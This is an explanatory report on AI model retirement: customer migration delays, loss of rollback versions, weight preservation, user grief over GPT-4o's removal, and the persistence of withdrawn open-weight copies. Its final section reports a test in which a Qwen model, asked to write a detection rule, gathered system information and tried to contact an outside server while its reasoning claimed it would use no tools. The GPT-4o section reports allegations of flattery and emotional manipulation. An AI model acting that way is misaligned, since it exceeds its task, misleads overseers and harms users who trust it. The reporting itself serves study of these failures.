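Retirement is harder for customers with a fine-tuned version, which shuts down with its base model, because OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has to start training a replacement on a newer model by 6 January, use a model that isn't fine-tuned, or switch to another provider.

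### How quickly customers change models

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what customers do with this notice using GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every saved change, or commit. Kim searched for commit messages that named a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google along with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Software matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and in 3,933 of these cases the model had already shut down, so Kim could compare the dates.

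Of those 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown. But two graduate researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations away from a retired model. Some of the others just updated a list of models, and some moved a project onto such a model.

False matches were more common among commits made before the shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of migrations made after it. For example, if 28 of 100 matched commits came before the shutdown and 72 came after, the uncorrected late share is 72%. If 45% of the early commits and 80% of the late ones are genuine migrations, about 13 early and 58 late migrations remain, and the late share rises to 82%. Kim's estimate, which applies a separate rate for each provider, is also 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

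The median switch came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late switches, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through at least two retirements were late 73% of the time on both the first and the later ones, although their later switches came sooner after the shutdown.

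A late switch doesn't always mean something had broken. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Combining the 40% with the 82% suggests that roughly a third of all migrations were emergency repairs. That is much less alarming than the headline figure, but it is still a lot of broken software.

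Some failures went unnoticed because the program caught the error and carried on, showing an apology, an empty result or made-up demonstration data. This happened in 8% of the genuine migrations. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. The readers agreed on 118 genuine migrations, and the programmer named a pinned, dated snapshot as the cause in only 6 of them. Kim treats that count as a minimum because the readers often disagreed about it.

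### Whether longer notice helps

Kim's strongest recommendation to providers is to give more notice. An estimated 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, after notices of 60 to 114 days. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, about 13% were late. In a statistical model Kim fitted to the individual commits, making the notice 2.7 times longer cuts the odds of a late switch by about three quarters. Starting from 89% at 60 days, this would make about 67% of switches late at 163 days and 41% at a year.

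The results for individual retirements are less tidy. These shares are not corrected for false matches:

| What the provider retired | Days of notice | Matched commits | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
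| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Across all the retirements Kim lists, about 86% of the commits after Anthropic's notices were late, compared with about 78% after OpenAI's notices of six to eight months. The difference was small, given that OpenAI's notices were two or three times as long. Six months' notice did not prevent late commits for GPT-4's vision preview, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest notice of any Anthropic model in the study but the worst result among them.

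Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the Assistants API, which is a poor comparison. Kim points out that its users had to rewrite their software, which people tend to plan, whereas most customers of a retired model only need to change a name. The API also shut down on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim's data ends, so many late switches hadn't happened yet. If late switches follow the usual pace, with 27% of them in the first month, the late share will rise above a third. That would still be far better than 89%, and close to the 41% that Kim's formula predicts.

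The study has other limits. Kim is its only author, and the two readers belonged to Kim's own research group. It covers only public code, so it may not describe banks or hospitals, whose software is private and whose engineers may watch retirement dates more carefully. A project abandoned when its model was retired leaves no commit to count, and one that stopped using a model in time but cleaned up its code later counts as late. Still, the study is good evidence that small public projects don't switch models until they have to.

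In early March 2026, Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Customers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model from February to July, with no increase before or after either date. By contrast, fixes rose to 25 times their usual number in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns. Google's customers may have ignored a date that had already moved once, or few of the projects in the sample may have depended on the model. Kim could not tell which from the commits.

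### What a change of model involves

Switching usually takes little work. The median change added 6 lines of code for applications that only send prompts and read answers, 63 for software that lets the model use tools, 155 for software that looks up documents for the model, and 693 for applications built on a fine-tuned model, though that last group had only 62 commits. Among the migrations that the two readers confirmed, the more complex kinds added between 224 and 411 lines.

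Programmers could make most of these changes even smaller by keeping the model's name in a settings file. In 94% of migrations they had to edit the source code, and in 26% they had to change the name in at least three files.

Changing the model name in a program is sometimes not enough to move it to a new model. Anthropic's models from the 4.7 generation on reject requests that set "temperature", a control for randomness, to anything other than its default. A program that used another value with Sonnet 4.5 will fail on Sonnet 5.5 until a developer removes the setting. Even if requests succeed, the new model may answer differently, and only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test that could detect this. Most developers who had pinned a version to avoid surprise updates therefore probably accepted a new model at the deadline without checking it.

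Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to another company's model, so a provider loses few customers when it retires a model. Kim argues that longer notice would therefore cost providers little. A few projects already sent their requests through software that can switch between providers. Their fixes were fairly short, but 70% of the fixes still came late.

Retirement emails go to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left, and several programmers learned of a retirement from the error message. Kim also proposes that providers put a warning in each answer from a model that is about to be retired. OpenAI now publishes a shutdown date that customers' software can look up, so a company could set its tests to fail a month beforehand. Kim believes such a check would have prevented most of the late switches in the study.

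### Running out of earlier versions

Every retirement also removes a version that a developer or customer might want to go back to. This hardly matters for a fault that appears within weeks, because the previous version is nearly always still available. In early December 2026, Anthropic was serving sixteen active models and two that it had scheduled for retirement.

Faults that take a year to notice are harder to roll back. On 30 November Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, which left Sonnet 4.6, released in February, as the oldest Sonnet there. If researchers had established in December that a change in training had made every Sonnet from 4.6 onward slightly more likely to encourage emotional dependence, customers would have had no unaffected Sonnet to go back to unless a cloud partner still offered one. They could have moved to an older model from another line, such as Opus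 4.5, but Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January.

Retirement can also push customers toward a model that few people have tried. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 and recommended Sonnet 5.5, released two days earlier. Cautious customers could choose the older Sonnet 5 or 4.6 instead, but they would have to move again sooner.

In one case involving voice software, pinning a version only delayed the move to a newer one. A customer reported on OpenAI's forum that non-English voice agents performed worse with the undated name gpt-realtime-mini than with its dated October 2025 snapshot. OpenAI had already announced in April 2026 that it would retire the dated snapshot, and the shutdown came on 23 July. Customers who preferred that snapshot had to accept the newer one, which shuts down on 20 January 2027.

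Retirement also improves safety by eventually moving people off models with weaker safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their new models as safer. But Anthropic retires models to free capacity, and OpenAI has cited declining use and a wish to make it easier to choose the right model. These reasons have little to do with whether a particular version is harmful, so the companies retire sound old versions on the same schedule as poor ones.

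### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to keep the option of making old models available again, and called the commitment a small, low-cost first step. The company also interviews each retiring model and writes a report that it stores with the weights.

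Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the harms of retiring models that the company hopes to reduce. People lose a model they value, researchers can no longer study it or compare it with newer ones, and retirement may create risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. The loss to research matters for judging releases, because a researcher who wants to know whether flattery has worsened over three years needs to ask the three-year-old model and today's the same questions.

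Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but has set no date. Until then, customers and researchers cannot use a model that exists only as a stored file.

The obstacle is the cost of serving them. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. A simple formula shows why:

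cost = (number of models × cost of keeping one ready) + (total requests × cost per request)

When a company retires a model, most of the model's users switch to another one, so the cost of answering requests stays about the same. The company saves the cost of keeping the model ready, which it pays even if hardly anyone uses it. With invented but plausible figures, a model that needs 32 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $560,000 a year to keep ready. Storing two terabytes of weights at $25 per terabyte a month costs $600 a year.

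One reader of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned the argument by asking how OpenAI could then offer around a hundred models. Older models are often smaller and need fewer chips, which may be part of the answer, and OpenAI has been cutting its list sharply in 2026. Another reader proposed starting old models up from time to time, for the models' own sake. That would be much cheaper than serving them continuously, and it would also show whether a stored version still runs on current chips and software before anyone needed it in an emergency.

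Whether a company should keep a version running depends on how likely the company is to need it. Suppose waiting a week to restore a stored version would cost $10 million in harm and lost business. By the invented figures above, keeping the version running is worth the money if the chance of needing it in a given year is more than about 5.6%. The chance could easily be that high for last month's version and is probably far lower for one from three years ago.

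Companies also sometimes keep a model available to only some customers. Google closed Gemini 2.5 to new customers to ensure enough capacity for existing ones. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date if they pay for dedicated servers. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use it in the Claude app, and developers can request API access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

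## People attached to a retired model

After protests in August 2025 from people who valued GPT-4o, OpenAI also restored the old model to ChatGPT's paying users. It retired the model six months later.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. Many of them asked for it back in a question-and-answer session Altman held on Reddit. He agreed to let subscribers choose GPT-4o and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to offer it, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The model returned within days.

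In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they talked about something emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system switched models in sensitive conversations as a safety measure. A new petition asked OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Conversations begun with GPT-4o continue on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

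OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), from the #keep4o movement to save the model, gives ChatGPT's total as about 800 million users. On that total, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people, or fewer if OpenAI counted only those who opened ChatGPT that day. The movement objects that most of the 800 million were free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A daily figure also undercounts people who used the model once or twice a week.

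The largest petition to keep GPT-4o began in April 2025, before the first removal. It had more than 20,000 signatures by February 2026, according to the Free Press Journal (2026), and 23,930 by October. A petition to give paying users permanent access, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o*, collected 1,196 signatures, and one asking OpenAI to release the weights for research collected 472. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes.

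GPT-4o stayed in the API after February, but without the version that ChatGPT's users knew. OpenAI had offered that version to developers only under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which it withdrew on 17 February. The newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024, so nobody could pin the 2025 version. According to ITHome, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the oldest snapshot, from May 2024 (see *Pinned versions and retirement dates* for the others).

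### What the protesters said

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest. She collected 1,482 public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Two researchers read every post and gave it any of ten labels that applied, such as treating the model as a companion or relying on it for productivity.

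About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and described its sudden removal as a huge blow. Another had named their chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o he was not Rui.

The Free Press Journal, summarising a report in Wired, also reported that over 33% of the posts in the study described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion. Both figures are probably too high. Lai writes that she counted a post only when both researchers applied the label, but the 22.5% in her table for companionship is the share that the first researcher marked. The second marked 16.7%. They disagreed on 10.2% of the posts, so both applied the label to (22.5 + 16.7 − 10.2) ÷ 2, or about 14.5%. By the same calculation, both marked about 29% of the posts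 as treating the model as more than a tool.

Lai also looked at how disappointment turned into a campaign. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 16 (52%) also demanded rights, such as a say in which model to use, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Grief and affection were no more common in the posts about coercion. The movement's press release says this proves that the uprising was mathematically predictable, and that the study established a neurological kind of bereavement. But Lai measured only the wording of posts, and 16 posts are too few to prove much.

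Wu collected a larger sample of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. A post could give up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 that gave any, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. So far Wu has compared only its sorting by reason with a human reader's, on 200 posts, and the two agreed moderately well.

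Neither sample represents everyone who used GPT-4o. People who switched to GPT-5 without complaint had no reason to use the hashtag.

### Distress after a chatbot changes

Posts in a campaign can't show whether people felt worse than before. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this. It lists 30 occasions since 2023 when a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, Reddit had enough discussion to compare the 90 days before the change with the 14 days after it. The study used software to detect wording typical of anxiety, depression, loneliness and other kinds of distress in 7.1 million posts and comments, and used three unrelated forums to allow for general trends.

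After an average change, the odds that a post contained anxious language immediately rose by 10%, stressed language by 6% and suicidal language by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain, and its 95% range includes no increase.

Do and colleagues also compared changes with and without four features that a company could assess in advance:

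| Feature | Cases, out of 30 | Difference in the odds of distressed language |
|---|---|---|
| The change removed or restricted something the relationship relied on | 22 | Suicidal 46% higher, loneliness 35%, stress 12%, depression 10% |
| The company offered no practical help with the change | 22 | Loneliness 49% higher, depression 8% |
| The company gave too little warning or explanation | 20 | No clear difference at first; depression then rose 1.4% a day faster |
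| The change affected children or another vulnerable group | 9 | No clear difference |

The estimates depend on only 19 cases, and several estimates have ranges that include zero. The software looks for words and short phrases, so it may have counted posts about a chatbot's "death" as signs that the writer was in danger. A shutdown could also bring upset people to a forum they seldom visit. Either would make the increase look larger than any change in people's state of mind.

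Some of the distress faded. After the changes that most disrupted a relationship, the odds of anxious language fell by 2.5% a day relative to the other cases.

The same framework shows an advantage of quick rollbacks. Do and colleagues rated the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as low on the first feature, because users still had the same model, and the later removal of GPT-4o as high. A developer can withdraw a five-day-old version without ending many relationships, because few people can have become attached to it, but this is no longer true after fifteen months.

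*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a study that compared Reddit posts written after GPT-5 arrived with posts written after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Replika's users showed stronger signs of loss. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for the old version. The same researchers asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, and the users ranked their companion above every other technology and below only a pet.

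### Why users may resist a correction

Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. In November, seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to ITHome. OpenAI said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy" emotional reliance. If the lawsuits are right, removing GPT-4o was partly a safety correction, and the August protest led OpenAI to reverse it.

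*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The researchers ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times each, and had software score the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10. The three models scored almost the same for empathy, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-4o averaged 8.41 for recognising that someone was in danger, and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20. In a conversation about a minor's self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

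GPT-4o did better on one safety measure, avoiding advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 on this measure, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. The combined scores did not differ significantly. The Keemans' company owns the scoring software. They used GPT-4o through the API, so they may have tested an older version than the one people were mourning. Their empathy score could also miss qualities such as humour and rhythm that users may have meant by warmth.

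The movement argues that GPT-4o helped people whom other models served badly. Some autistic users relied on it to sort out their emotions and put thoughts into words. In the movement's survey of 604 people, 47% of those who used the model as a disability aid said their therapist viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view. Among the same users, 79% said GPT-4o had become harder or impossible to use because OpenAI switched sensitive conversations to other models. A survey by campaigners is likely to reach people for whom the model worked well and miss those who gave it up because it harmed them. But it does show what some users stood to lose. They had done nothing wrong by building their routines around a product on sale.

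The Stanford study of personal dilemmas found that users tend to like flattery from a model. People whose judgement has suffered from it may not notice, and may oppose the correction because they value the flattery. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal.

Letting people choose the old version can concentrate the harm. For example, a million people might use a model, and 10,000 of them might depend on it in a harmful way. The developer releases a safer version but keeps the old one as an option. If 60% of the dependent users and 1% of the others stay with the old version, it will have 15,900 users, of whom 6,000, or 38%, are dependent, up from 1% before the change. The old version will have 40% fewer dependent users, but its remaining users will need much more care, on average, than the original million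 did.

The exposure measure used earlier for the April 2025 update ignores how long each person is exposed, which matters a great deal for emotional dependence. By that measure, GPT-4o's extra 190 days in ChatGPT amount to only about 0.19 days of full traffic if 0.1% of users were using it. The share was probably higher in the autumn, but even an average of 1% would give only 1.9 days.

Users also fought OpenAI's narrower correction, which switched sensitive conversations to another model but left GPT-4o available for everything else. In Wu's sample, 21% of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in the model's behaviour, including this switching. According to the movement, Altman conceded in October that the restrictions had been too tight.

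However, opposition to a model's retirement is not evidence that the model is harmful. Users would also have protested if GPT-4o had done them nothing but good, just as people grieve for pets that were good for them. To distinguish harmful dependence from benefit, researchers would have to follow users for months after the change. People with a harmful dependence should eventually do better without the model, and people it had been helping should do worse. Do and colleagues' study covered only 14 days, which is too short to tell. Developers who treat every protester as a victim of the model will ignore sound objections. Treating protest as proof of value will make it very hard to withdraw a flattering model.

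Governments can also force such a separation. In July 2026 China began enforcing rules against AI services that lead to emotional dependence, and some users have since described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

### Ways of easing a retirement

Companies have few obligations to help users through the loss of a companion, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). In the 30 cases Do and colleagues examined, only 10 companies gave adequate warning of the changes and only 8 offered any practical help.

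OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users no notice in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in 2026, although the movement says Altman had promised plenty. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the Kim who studied late migrations) in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, and the most attached people benefited most. This is the best direct evidence for notice, but losing a chatbot after a year is very different from losing one after a single session. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, but most of the 58 users in a study by Jaime Banks still experienced it as an emotional loss, often as a death.

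Notice also gives people time to organise. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than in August, when it gave no warning. But the campaign was already six months old by February, so the notice alone doesn't explain the peak.

By restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI in effect gave subscribers a six-month overlap when they could use both old and new models. The company reported that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2 by the end. Some of that shift was involuntary, because subscribers had to select GPT-4o themselves and the system sometimes overrode their choice. Do and colleagues' results on practical help offer some support for a period of overlap, because they counted continued access to an old model as help.

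The drawback of overlap is that the faulty version stays in use. A developer can limit this by closing the old version to new users, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, and by keeping stricter safety measures on it. It can also announce the retirement date at the start. OpenAI did not set a date in August, and the movement says that in October Altman told users there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. Many users therefore saw the January announcement as a broken promise, which a fixed date would have avoided.

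Style settings let users make a newer model friendlier while keeping its better handling of crises. If the Keemans are right that measured empathy didn't change, much of what people missed may be tone, which settings can alter. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) doubted that the settings would satisfy GPT-4o's most devoted users, and a common complaint in Wu's sample was the lack of an equivalent replacement. OpenAI's evidence was that people had moved to the new model, which doesn't show that the settings reduced anyone's distress. A warmth setting could also bring back some of the flattery, so a developer should test for it at the warmest setting.

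**Keeping or exporting chats.** When a newer model continues an old conversation, the user keeps the record, but the replies have a different manner. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains that grief is harder to resolve when the companion seems to have died but is technically still there. Exporting the chats lets people try to rebuild the companion elsewhere, as many Soulmate users did. Inflection gave users of its assistant, Pi, tools to export their chats. Do and colleagues counted export as practical help but grouped it with refunds, farewells and other measures, so their results can't show whether it works on its own.

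Export would probably do little for people who believed, like Rui's owner, that the companion was inseparable from the model. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), however, describes members of a Reddit group for people with AI partners exchanging advice on how to recover a companion's familiar manner after an update. Members also report that personalities drift even when the model version hasn't changed, so keeping the old version might not give them the stability they want.

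Some of GPT-4o's supporters have stopped asking OpenAI to serve the model and now want its weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked the company to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. Those ratings don't cover flattery or emotional dependence, the subject of the November lawsuits. Storing the weights would let OpenAI decide later, but publishing them would make the retirement impossible to enforce (see *Open weights that have already been copied*).

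## Open weights that have already been copied

If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, as some of the model's supporters have asked, it could never fully retire the model. Developers of open-weight models accept this from the start. They upload the weights to a public hub, usually Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. If a release proves faulty, the developer can delete the page but not the copies other people have already made.

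### What deleting the page does

A program that runs an open-weight model typically refers to it by the name of its page, downloads the weight and settings files the first time, and reads them from the local disk after that. If the developer deletes the page, the program fails on machines that don't have the files yet but still works on machines that do.

Many more copies exist under other people's names. A mirror is an exact copy on another page. A quantised copy stores each weight less precisely, so the model fits on a smaller computer. A fine-tune continues the training on new examples, and a merge combines the weights of two or more models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, counts a model as derived from another only if it starts from the other's weights, not if it just shares the same design or code. A derived model can therefore inherit a fault, although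 further training may weaken or strengthen it.

Copies of open weights can appear within hours of release. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, described running it the same day on a desktop machine, using quantised copies made by a group called Unsloth. The model's 125 billion weights would take up about 250 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, while the smaller of Willison's copies took up 72.5 gigabytes. If Alibaba had deleted its page that evening, his copies would have kept working.

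### Three withdrawals

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a fine-tune of Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B. They deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model by then and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, kept serving it.

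That same week OctoAI published the results of a toxicity test by another company, Vijil. WizardLM-2 scored 98.3 out of 100 on 9,900 prompts and the original Mixtral-8x22B scored 89.5, where higher is better. Both companies had products to sell, but the separate results agree. WizardLM-2 did better than the original on seven of the nine tests, equalled it on one, and did worse only on a test of 50 adversarial prompts, where it failed two. So the model Microsoft withdrew was probably less toxic than the one it was built on, which remained available.

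Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, much later in the model's life. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train such models, contained links to child abuse images. They called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. LAION deleted more than 2,000 links and released a clean index, but this did not change models already trained on the old one. Runway took the model off Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why it was still there. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained.

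The deletion mainly inconvenienced people whose software pointed at Runway's page. On 30 August, a developer called dn6 explained on Hugging Face that anyone with a saved copy could keep using it, and everyone else could point their software at another page with the same model. When a forum user called aki0327 later got an error from the old address, somebody replied with the address of a page holding the same files. Users had a working substitute within a day, and Runway's statement gave no safety reason to avoid using one.

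In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Gemma, Google's family of open models, had fabricated criminal allegations against her. According to VentureBeat, Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, to prevent confusion. Google never tried to withdraw the weights, and developers could still download Gemma or use it through Google's API.

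Blackburn replied in November with a letter that her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). She argued that the removal did nothing about the copies that developers had already built into hundreds of applications. She was right about the copies, though the removal did stop people from asking Gemma such questions in AI Studio. Her letter also referred to a model "downloaded by more than 200 million people", but the number of downloads can exceed the number of people, because one company may download the same model every time it sets up a server.

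Google had told Blackburn that all language models make such errors. She answered that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent the allegation when asked the same question. This suggests that the error was avoidable, though one correct answer doesn't show that Gemini is generally free of the fault. Google could move users of its own website and API to a better model, but it could not do the same for people running Gemma themselves.

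### The chance of removing every copy

Suppose that 1,000 copies of a faulty model exist and that the developer manages to get each one removed with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If 1,000 copies exist and each removal independently has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance of removing them all is about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies remain. For even a 50% chance of removing them all, each removal would need to succeed 99.93% of the time.

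Real removals aren't independent, since one hub may host hundreds of copies and delete them together. But private copies are much harder to remove. If 990 copies are on a hub, each with a 99.9% chance of being removed, and the other ten are on private computers, each with a 50% chance of being deleted, the chance that none survives is about 0.04%. Without the ten private copies, it would be 37%.

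How much the remaining copies matter depends on the fault. If the model gives bad medical advice, removing 990 of 1,000 copies prevents 99% of the harm, provided the other ten are used no more than the removed ones were. If criminals can use the model to write malware, one remaining copy is enough for the harm to continue, because its owner can copy it again.

Some people deliberately keep removed models available. According to 404 Media, when Civitai, a site for image-generating models, deleted models that imitate real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users also built a separate website where anyone can find a copy by entering the model's old name, its old link or its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents.

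Pirate Face's home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, advertises links to open models that nobody can take down. Torrents let users download a file from each other instead of from a central server, so there is no single page to delete. A file stays available only while somebody keeps sharing it, so a torrent will preserve a notorious model much better than an obscure one.

### How many derivatives a popular model has

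Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts the derivative models on Hugging Face. The figures for Meta below follow from the report's ratios.

| Original developer or family | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 151,448 |
| Google | 82,506 |
| Meta, all models | About 58,000 |
| Meta's Llama only | About 32,000 |

In the first seven months of 2026, users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, more than a quarter of Hugging Face's total appeared in 2026. Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives of more than 460 models, according to Fortune (2026), but it may be including copies elsewhere or counting differently. Hugging Face's lower figure works out at about 330 for each Qwen model, though the popular ones will have far more and many will have hardly any.

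*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. Its example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 derivatives across five generations. Thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tunes came directly from IBM's model, and the rest all descend from two of those fine-tunes.

Corrections spread slowly through this structure. If IBM fixed a fault in Granite, somebody could make new quantised copies in hours, but each fine-tuner would have to repeat the training on the corrected model, and the next person down the chain would have to wait for that before doing the same. If each person in the chain had a 50% chance of rebuilding, the fix would reach a model four steps below IBM's only about 6% of the time.

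Most faulty models have few or no fine-tuned derivatives. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that they had flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 of them (0.8%) had been fine-tuned into other models, producing 419 derivatives in total. More of them, 657, were used directly in 1,239 of the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. For a typical faulty model, a developer would do better to contact a few application builders than to search for fine-tunes.

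These counts depend on people declaring which model they started from. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the label for this on Hugging Face's 2.9 million model pages is optional, unverified and often missing. The paper presents a tool that compares samples of models' weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes, roughly 1 to 2% of the file. It can also estimate the proportions of the original models in a merged model. A hub could use such a tool to find unlabelled copies of a withdrawn model. The paper treats wrongly identifying a model as a copy as a greater concern than missing one, and the same would be true for a hub that deleted pages based on the tool's results.

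Models trained on another model's answers don't contain its weights, so these counts leave them out (see *Outputs, data and actions that outlast the version*).

### A fault reported two months after release

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, reported a fault in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead gathered information about its computer and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The model had written in its reasoning that it would use no outside tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

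Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service whose AI agents take 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time, while a small company whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would see at most about one every 100 days. At that rate, a tester would have to watch about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, so Alibaba could easily have missed it.

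Nobody has established the cause. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suggested Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, so the model learned to do the same. Cohere also typed the start of a network command and let the model finish it, and some of the addresses the model filled in belonged to Alibaba. Critics objected that this method steers the model towards the behaviour and can't show how often it happens unprompted. Cohere competes with Qwen and had an interest in the finding, but it published the raw records of its tests so that others could check them. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was very hard to assign a motive.

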